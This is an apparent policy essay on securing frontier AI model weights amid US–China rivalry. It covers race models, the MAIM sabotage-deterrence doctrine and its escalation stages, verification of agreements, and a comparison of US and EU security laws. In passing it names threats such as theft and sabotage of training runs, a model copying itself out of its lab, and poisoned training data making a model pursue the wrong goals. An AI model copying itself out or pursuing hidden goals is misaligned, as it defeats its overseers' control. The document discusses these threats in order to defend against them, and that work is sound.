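China may feel threatened by security measures that the US considers prudent. Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. The steps one country takes to make itself safer often make another feel less safe, and the second country's response can leave both worse off. In the standard analysis, "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the problem depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The danger is greatest when attacking is easier and the preparations look alike, because even a peaceful country then has to prepare much as an aggressive one would.

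### Whether a locked lab looks defensive

Weight security is purely defensive in the sense that it gives the United States no new means of acting against China, and China could secure its own weights without taking anything from the United States. But it is hard to distinguish from offensive preparation, because the protected models could be used offensively.

A model like Claude Mythos can break into computer systems, so securing its weights also protects a possible weapon. Missile defences raise a similar worry. They cannot destroy a city, but a country with them may be more willing to strike first because it has less to fear from retaliation.

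A very secure lab would also look much like a secret weapons project. A company following the SL5 draft would keep its best model off the internet, in shielded buildings with vetted staff. A company trying to gain a permanent lead over every rival would do the same. Chinese analysts could see the buildings by satellite and might notice that the researchers had stopped publishing, but they couldn't tell from either whether the company was spending its time on safety tests or on racing ahead.

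Officials add to the alarm when they talk about winning. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of AI, "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, presented the remark as a sign of American anxiety. A Chinese planner who reads such statements alongside plans for near-total secrecy has some reason to assume the worst. But a government can tighten security without using this rhetoric.

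### What models of a race predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of rivals who can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0, which makes disaster certain, and 1, which makes it impossible. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If that AI causes a disaster, every team loses everything. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival building the AI safely. At full enmity, the team considers that outcome as bad as a disaster.

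Suppose two teams at full enmity have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.0, and both know these numbers. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0.8, and the laggard could win with any safety level below 0.2. The laggard would do so, because it prefers even a small chance of a safe victory to losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.6, where the laggard can't get ahead even by giving up safety completely. The chance of disaster is then 40%.

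The original model does not include theft, but the example can be extended to cover it. Suppose the laggard steals the leader's AI model, which raises the laggard's capability to 1.5.

| Situation | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.6 | 40% |
| A theft that both teams know about | 0.1 | 90% |
| A theft that the leader does not notice | Just under 0.5 | Just over 50% |

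If the leader knows about the theft, it cuts its safety level to 0.1 to stay in front. If it doesn't notice, it stays at 0.6, and the thief can win with a safety level just under 0.5. An undetected theft is therefore less dangerous in this example than a detected one, but preventing the theft is safer than either.

Enmity matters as much as the lead. If each team minded the other's safe victory only half as much, the leader could be completely safe before the theft, because the laggard would rather lose to a safe winner than gamble. But after a theft that both teams knew about, the chance of disaster would still be 80%.

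Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that teams can take more risks when they know more about capabilities. Suppose two teams at full enmity have random capabilities between 0 and 2. The average chance of disaster is 42% if both know both capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows even its own. In that last case, a team that chooses complete safety has an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55%, but a win would then carry a 10% chance of disaster, so its chance of winning safely would fall slightly, to just over 49%.

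Every real lab knows something about its own capability, so the relevant comparison is between a 42% and a 33% chance of disaster. That difference seems to favor secrecy, since a lab that is hard to spy on also hides its progress, but it depends on the assumptions. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 67% in both cases.

In this model, even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) vary the importance of a small advantage in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race more decisive when a small lead gives a larger chance of winning, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply to win. On balance, the race is less risky when both sides know each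 other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive.

Someone who expects the first superintelligence to decide the US–China race has a reason to hide how far American labs have got, while someone who expects a long race has a reason to reveal it. Neither has a reason to leave the weights unprotected, because a developer can publish a model's test results and still keep its weights secure.

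Theft of a finished model may also lead a second country to use a dangerous system, because it lets that country catch up quickly. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. In its analysis, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up.

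Nobody has tested these models against a real race to build advanced AI, so the percentages only illustrate the incentives. But the models show that securing weights and hiding progress can affect risk differently.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues more broadly that the assumptions that seem to justify racing also make it extremely dangerous. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China would see an American victory as a threat to its survival and might go to war to prevent it. A race would also make loss of control more likely, and a victory would concentrate so much power that it could undermine American democracy.

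Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both countries would prefer restraint to a race, but each will race if it expects the other to. To escape it, each country needs evidence that the other is holding back, but neither has to become less selfish.

The argument is strongest against hawks who expect one decisive victory. Hawks who expect years of competition with no end point reject its first assumption and can protect the American lead without falling into the trap it describes. For weight security, the argument is mostly about what a country does inside its secured labs. If a government secured its labs but refused all outside checks, China would get little of the evidence it needs before it can show restraint.

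### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the United States and China already deter each other through the threat of sabotage. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a country that tries to dominate the others through AI, or risks losing control of its system, has to expect rivals to disable its project first.

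The rivals could do this in stages of increasing severity:

1. They spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. They steal weights, secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. They openly attack data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons, or delete code.
4. They bomb data centres or power plants.
5. They threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

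Hendrycks and colleagues consider the early stages fairly easy because they think an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, is enough to spy on most AI companies. Full physical protection would be hard. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push a project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

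Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that countries should preserve this mutual vulnerability. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences because a country protected from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. The paper proposes a similar understanding that neither side will heavily fortify its largest data centres.

SL5 would weaken this deterrent because it should block most of the spying and quiet sabotage in the first two stages. China would know less about American projects, so it might assume the worst about them. If it decided to stop one, it would have fewer options short of bombing. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, IAPS researcher Delaney therefore advises those who prefer MAIM to an American race not to pursue the top level of cybersecurity. He adds that weak security might keep the peace, because if China expected to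 be able to steal American models even late in the race, it would be less afraid of falling far behind and have less reason to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless want to keep weights away from terrorists and criminals. Hendrycks's own ranking partly reconciles these aims by putting protection at SL3 or SL4 ahead of protection against superpowers. In practice the two kinds of protection are hard to separate, since a gang with a good hacking model may find the same flaw that a Chinese agency was using.

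### Doubts that the deterrent exists

Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and gives his own rough probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
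| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its supporters describe.

His analysis lists objections to each claim. One objection to the first is that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, so the government might not recognise the danger in time. Another is that China's nuclear weapons could protect it even from a country with superintelligence.

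On the second, an attack on American soil could start a war. There is also no clear point at which a project becomes intolerable, because an AI company can add chips and automate its research gradually. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer threshold, since a nuclear strike either happens or does not. Delaney replies that some uncertainty can itself deter, and that China could begin with small attacks that show where its limits are.

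On the third point, the United States might see backing down as weakness, dismiss Chinese threats as a bluff, or spread its training across sites that are hard to attack.

Keeping labs insecure for the sake of this deterrent would probably do harm, because weak labs are easier to rob, and Delaney puts the chance of the benefit appearing at one in four. That is a poor trade for a hawk or for a safety advocate worried about misuse. It looks better to someone who thinks a unilateral American race would probably end in catastrophe and sees no other way to stop it. Even that person should prefer inspections if China would accept them, because inspections can reassure a rival without also helping criminals. There is some time to arrange them, since SL5's designers don't expect labs to be able to reach it before 2028 or 2029.

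### Why agreements need secure weights

In a trust dilemma, each country needs a way to check that the other is keeping its promises. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could do this. It covers how a country could locate another's AI chips, confirm that they are not being used for a large training run, and confirm that a safety test was run on the real model.

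Inspection is the easiest way to find chips. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that no one removes any. They could start immediately if governments let them in. Chips that transmit their location would be less intrusive, but manufacturers would first have to make them hard to tamper with.

Confirming what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a record of its work, and a verifier could repeat some of that work on machines both countries trust. If the records account for nearly all the chip time, too little is left for a secret training run. Another method is to connect chips in small groups of, say, 128 and severely limit the data that can pass in or out of each group. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently be used together for a large training run.

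The SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data works similarly to Scher and Thiergart's, but it stops a thief from quickly copying the weights, while theirs lets a foreign inspector confirm that the chips are not training a new model. With suitable hardware, one connection might serve both purposes.

If a model's weights leak, no inspector can account for every copy. A country might agree to run a dangerous model only in a monitored data centre, but that promise does little good if someone else is running a stolen copy elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest using strong security to keep the weights in the data centre and monitoring it closely. They list protection against theft among the work that has to begin early, because most verification methods still need years of development.

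Secure labs can also admit inspectors more safely. A lab has good reason to refuse a Chinese delegation if anyone with access to the building could steal its weights, but if it keeps the weights in isolated enclaves, it can let inspectors count the chips outside those enclaves.

But better security could make the United States less willing to negotiate. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that an agreement might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if chip controls and very strong weight security preserved the American lead. Washington could then regulate frontier AI at home without fearing development elsewhere. Some hawks will therefore probably support security as a way to avoid an agreement, even though some safety advocates see it as preparation for one.

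Secrecy also makes verification harder. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China that researchers in either country can download an open-weight model and test it without having to trust each other. Checking a closed model requires special access. They suggest that Washington and Beijing start with a joint technical group on open-weight models, which are the easiest to check.

### How China has reacted so far

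Beijing has been tightening control over its own AI, though less firmly than some headlines suggest. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (July 2026) carried a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. One source said officials had also discussed making leaks or theft of private AI technology an offence under China's existing national security law. It was unclear whether the restrictions under discussion would take effect.

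On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company puts a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad, but not when it sells access to the model online. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write malicious software on their own.

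China may be copying American security measures, as the security dilemma would predict. But it also has its own reasons to tighten security, because its models have become more valuable as they sell around the world. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. Those fears are about what the model can do, so they would exist however well the US secured it. If China does respond to American security by tightening its own, that arms race would be fairly harmless, since it would make dangerous models in both countries harder for criminals to steal.

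Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States suppressed Chinese companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation". An American lab that moved its weights to an isolated network would not meet that condition. In the same statement, the ministry offered constructive talks on AI risks.

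Those talks went ahead despite the dispute. During Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

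In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted in January of stealing AI trade secrets. China promised "necessary measures" without saying what they would be, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The next day, the commerce ministry also condemned an American order that told civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and urged the United States to make good use of the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

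In these statements, the ministry objected to accusations, sanctions and bans, but not to American companies guarding their own weights. This is modest evidence that punishing China provokes it more than securing weights does. We can infer little from it about how China would react to SL5, because no lab has reached that level. The ministry also speaks mainly about trade, while the military and intelligence officials who would plan sabotage don't publish their views.

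### Keeping the protection and lowering the alarm

Several measures could reassure China without giving it the weights:

- **Publish safety tests.** American developers could report which dangers they tested for and how long they spent on testing before using a new model in research. Chinese officials would then have some evidence that the labs were not simply racing. Detailed scores could backfire if they showed that the two countries were almost level.
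- **Share security methods.** RAND's report and the SL5 draft are already public, so sharing more would cost little. It would help Chinese labs keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it would also make those labs harder for American intelligence to watch.
- **Accept inspections that reveal little.** Inspectors could count chips and check data limits without seeing any code. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could eventually examine a project on site and report only whether it complied, which a human inspector who had seen the secrets might find hard to do.
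- **Keep security separate from punishment.** The government could announce help for labs without attaching sanctions, bans or promises to beat China.
- **Write rules for the incident channel.** Each side could agree to report a stolen model or a sabotaged training run, and to ask for an explanation before retaliating.
- **Offer something for restraint.** In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The name comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power peacefully.

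Hawks could accept the first four fairly easily, except for foreign inspections. Hawks and safety advocates would disagree about the last, because it gives China useful technology in exchange for a promise.

A government can also watch for signs that tighter security is causing alarm. Chinese officials might start complaining about closed labs as well as sanctions, hackers might try to damage training runs they can no longer copy, or China might move its own frontier research to hidden sites. If these signs appeared as American labs approached SL5, the United States could offer inspections before it considered relaxing security.

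## Writing a law that serves both goals

The supporters of a security rule often talk about one goal while its wording serves the other. Four questions help a legislative adviser read the wording itself:

1. Who counts as the attacker? A rule that names only rival states suits the goal of keeping a lead over China. Preventing misuse also means covering criminals and employees who act alone.
2. What does the rule protect? Nonproliferation mostly needs protection for the weights of dangerous models. A lead also depends on methods and on the answers a rival could use for distillation.
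3. What triggers the duty? It can be a dangerous ability, or simply being among the most advanced models.
4. Who must act? The answer shows how strong the rule is, whichever goal it serves. A duty on an agency to give advice is much weaker than a duty on developers to follow it.

### From the House bill to Section 6601

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's bill against weight theft, would have had the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" for advanced models. In December 2025 Congress enacted a shorter provision on the same subject, Section 6601 of the *FY2026 NDAA* (2025), the annual defence act.

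| | House bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors" | "nation-state adversaries" |
| What it protects | Models, weights, designs and core algorithmic insights, against theft | AI technologies and their supply chain, against theft and sabotage |
| Trigger | The NSA director decides that a theft would gravely threaten national security | The technology is "advanced", which the section does not define |
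| Who must act | The NSA | The NSA |
| Government-run project | A study of how one might work | Nothing |
| Deadline | A progress report in 90 days and a full one in 270, with a public version | None |

Neither text defines its attackers precisely. "Highly resourced" would clearly cover the top two classes on RAND's scale and might cover a rich criminal syndicate. The House bill counted insider attacks as a method of theft, but the thief had to be a state or highly resourced, so it would cover an employee bribed by a foreign government but not an angry employee acting alone. Section 6601 excludes both the lone employee and the rich syndicate.

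This affects the order in which labs follow the advice more than the advice itself. A lab that adopted all the NSA's advice on stopping states would also keep out most criminals. But a lab that could afford only part of it would get no help deciding whether to stop criminals first.

The House bill's definition of theft included "exploitation of public interfaces", which is broad enough to cover distillation. That was probably deliberate, since Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office cited distillation by DeepSeek as background to the bill. Section 6601 doesn't define theft, but it adds sabotage, which both groups have reason to fear.

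The House bill and Section 6601 differ most in their triggers. The House bill gave examples of dangerous abilities, including expert-level skill in biological weapons, hacking, persuasion, autonomy and self-improvement. That list fits safety advocates' concerns, but a hawk could also accept it, since Aschenbrenner most feared losing a model that improves itself. Section 6601 instead directs the NSA to identify what would help adversaries make progress on advanced AI or let them compromise AI systems. The House bill could have covered a small biology model that could help design a pathogen but would do nothing for China's AI research. Under Section 6601, the NSA would have little reason to consider that model.

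The wording alone doesn't prove that anyone wanted to remove safety from the law. The House sponsors justified their bill by citing espionage, theft and American leadership, and did not mention loss of control. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gave similar reasons for endorsing it, although it also campaigns for binding safety rules. In MacKenzie's *New Bill Would Create "AI Security Playbook"*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, called protecting American AI innovations "a priority we all share". The announcement also cited cheap sabotage that could disable labs for months, which the House bill barely addressed.

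The shorter version may have come from the Senate. In *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, Mark Kelly's office describes a companion bill that covered sabotage and the supply chain and called for guidance instead of a playbook. The office's summary is much closer to Section 6601 than the House text is. It mentions neither the list of abilities nor the study of a government project, and gives no reason for leaving them out.

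Safety groups still supported parts of the enacted version. In *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, welcomed Section 6601 as one of several provisions that could make AI more reliable and easier to shut down. Section 6601 doesn't require either, but Apollo Research was probably thinking of sabotage, because the paper also says that an attacker who poisons training data can make a model pursue the wrong goals.

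### Whether the NSA guidance has appeared

The NSA does not appear to have published the guidance by 5 December 2026, almost a year after Section 6601 became law. Congress set no deadline, so the guidance isn't late. The NSA may have shared a classified version with some labs, which the section allows. Under the House bill's deadlines, a public version would have been due by 14 September.

In September the agency issued the distillation advisory with CISA and the FBI, which covers outputs and contains little about stolen files. In October NSA (2026) joined other agencies in advising organisations on how to prepare for and manage incidents involving "super intelligence". The unit responsible, formerly the AI Security Center, is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. Its web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, lists theft among the dangers the unit works on but offers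 no guidance on protecting weights.

A legislature can avoid this uncertainty by setting a date and requiring an unclassified version, as the House bill did. Details of attackers' latest methods could stay in a classified annex. Without a public version, neither China hawks nor safety advocates can tell whether the NSA is advising labs about the thieves each group worries about.

### NSPM-11

The White House's June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), told agencies to help secure data centres. Section 4(c) gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies may share warnings about threats, help vet staff, test defences, and fund joint security research that companies could not do alone.

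Section 4(c) mentions "malicious distillation attacks" without naming an attacker. The purpose is clearer from the memorandum's promise elsewhere of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, also uses the phrase "American AI dominance".

The section protects "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", so the models it covers change as better ones appear. A model that could help make a pathogen would lose this protection once it was no longer cutting-edge, even if no downloadable model could do the same. China hawks have less reason to object than safety advocates, since an outdated model is worth less to China.

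The agencies must offer partnerships, but companies can decline them. IAPS's *After Mythos* similarly proposed that the NSA offer frontier developers and their data centres voluntary help with detecting threats. A company may speak more freely to an agency that can't punish it. But on 30 November, almost two months after the deadline, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still argued that lab security should not be "a private business decision".

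### Rules that start from safety

California's *SB 53* (2025) begins with a list of dangers that includes AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It does not mention China. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", a phrase that covers spies, criminals and employees. The requirement also covers unauthorised changes to the weights, a form of sabotage, but not algorithmic insights or distillation.

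The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These thresholds are easy to check, but they don't measure how dangerous a model is. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might also pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that this might require another law.

SB 53 holds companies to their security promises but lets each one decide how much to promise. Companies that break a promise can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the law too weak to copy nationally. The group prefers the approach of New York's RAISE Act, which at the time required reasonable cybersecurity protections, and wants federal agencies to be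 able to set minimum standards.

SB 53 also has a gap that should worry both groups. Companies must report a theft of weights to the state only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a Chinese agency copied a model and used it for research, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law. If a gang stole the weights, the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt, too late for a warning to prevent that harm.

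The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Signing is voluntary, and the security chapter helps developers show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. A company could therefore leave out the strongest states by deciding that it does not expect attacks from them, though a frontier lab would struggle to defend that choice.

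The code is much more specific about protecting weights than SB 53 is. Signatories keep a register of every copy, encrypt the files, limit how fast data can leave, check the backgrounds of people who could access the weights, and examine training data for tampering. They also isolate models to stop them from copying themselves to outside systems. Each signatory reports its measures to the EU's AI Office and explains how far they match outside guidance. The code gives RAND's weight-security report as an example of such guidance.

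Under the code, the duty to secure a model's weights ends once the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This follows the logic of nonproliferation almost exactly, but the code doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other at hacking.

The table shows which attackers each text covers.

| Theft | House bill | Section 6601 | SB 53 | EU code |
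|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese agency copies an unreleased model | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the company expects such an attacker |
| A small gang steals a model that is good at hacking | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An employee acting alone leaks the weights | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A model copies itself out | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

### A provision both groups could support

A law that served both goals could combine the broad list of attackers in the safety rules with the state help in the national security texts. In outline, it might have five clauses:

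1. Purpose. The law aims to keep dangerous models away from anyone without permission to hold them, and to stop rival states from copying models that could speed up their AI research.
2. Attackers. Developers must protect covered models against criminals, insiders and the models themselves from the start. They must also protect them against the leading states by a fixed date, or before a model can automate AI research if that comes sooner.
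3. Assets. The duty covers theft of the weights and tampering with them, including during training. It covers a method only if the method could make a downloadable model much more dangerous or greatly speed up a rival's research. Safety test results remain open, except for details that would help an attacker.
4. Trigger. The duty begins when tests by the developer or CAISI show that a model gives serious help with biological weapons or hacking, or could greatly speed up AI research. It ends when anyone can download a model that is equal in that ability.
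5. Duties. The developer meets a minimum standard and lets an independent team try to steal the weights. It reports any unauthorised access to them within three days, even if nobody has been hurt, and tells the government about new dangerous abilities at once. The NSA publishes guidance within 270 days and helps any covered developer that asks.

The fourth clause does the most to reconcile the two groups. Its tests for biological weapons and hacking serve nonproliferation, and its test for speeding up research helps protect the American lead over China. The same rule for ending the duty suits both groups, because a Chinese laboratory can download a published model as easily as a criminal can. The rule compares models only on the ability that triggered the duty, so it also avoids the EU code's difficulty with models that have different strengths.

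The second clause names attackers rather than a security level because RAND's experts disagreed about whether the SL5 measures would work. If a better defence appears, the NSA can change its guidance without a new law. The independent test would show whether a developer had met the standard in practice. A developer that could not stop attacks by the leading states by the deadline would have to keep the model in a government-protected building or suspend its use until the developer could stop them.

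Cost is a serious objection. RAND studied seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and warned that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation and create barriers for small companies. Under this trigger, a startup with a dangerous model would have to meet the same security requirements as OpenAI. The government could lend the startup secure computing until it could afford its own. Fines should rise with revenue, since a penalty large enough to deter a leading lab could bankrupt a startup.

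The provision would leave out several protections that hawks want. It would not require developers to secure a frontier model that could save China six months but was not especially dangerous, though they could still ask for voluntary help under NSPM-11. Companies would remain responsible for protecting most training methods. The provision also does not cover distillation, partly because Congress has a separate bipartisan bill on federal guidance against it, reported by Johnson (2026) in *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Some hawks would also object to publishing safety results that show how advanced American labs are.

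Safety advocates would not get a power to stop a release or a required wait before a developer uses a new model in research. The provision also does little about a chief executive who misuses a model. Adding a power to stop releases would probably lose some hawks' support, so safety advocates would have to seek it in one of the broader bills before Congress or make it a condition of supporting this one.

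The annual defence act is the most likely route for such a law. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through it. If Congress would not accept new duties for developers, it could still make three small changes to Section 6601: add criminals and insiders to the attackers it covers, restore the list of dangerous abilities, and set a date for a public version of the guidance. Companies could still ignore the guidance, but it would cover the thieves that both groups fear.
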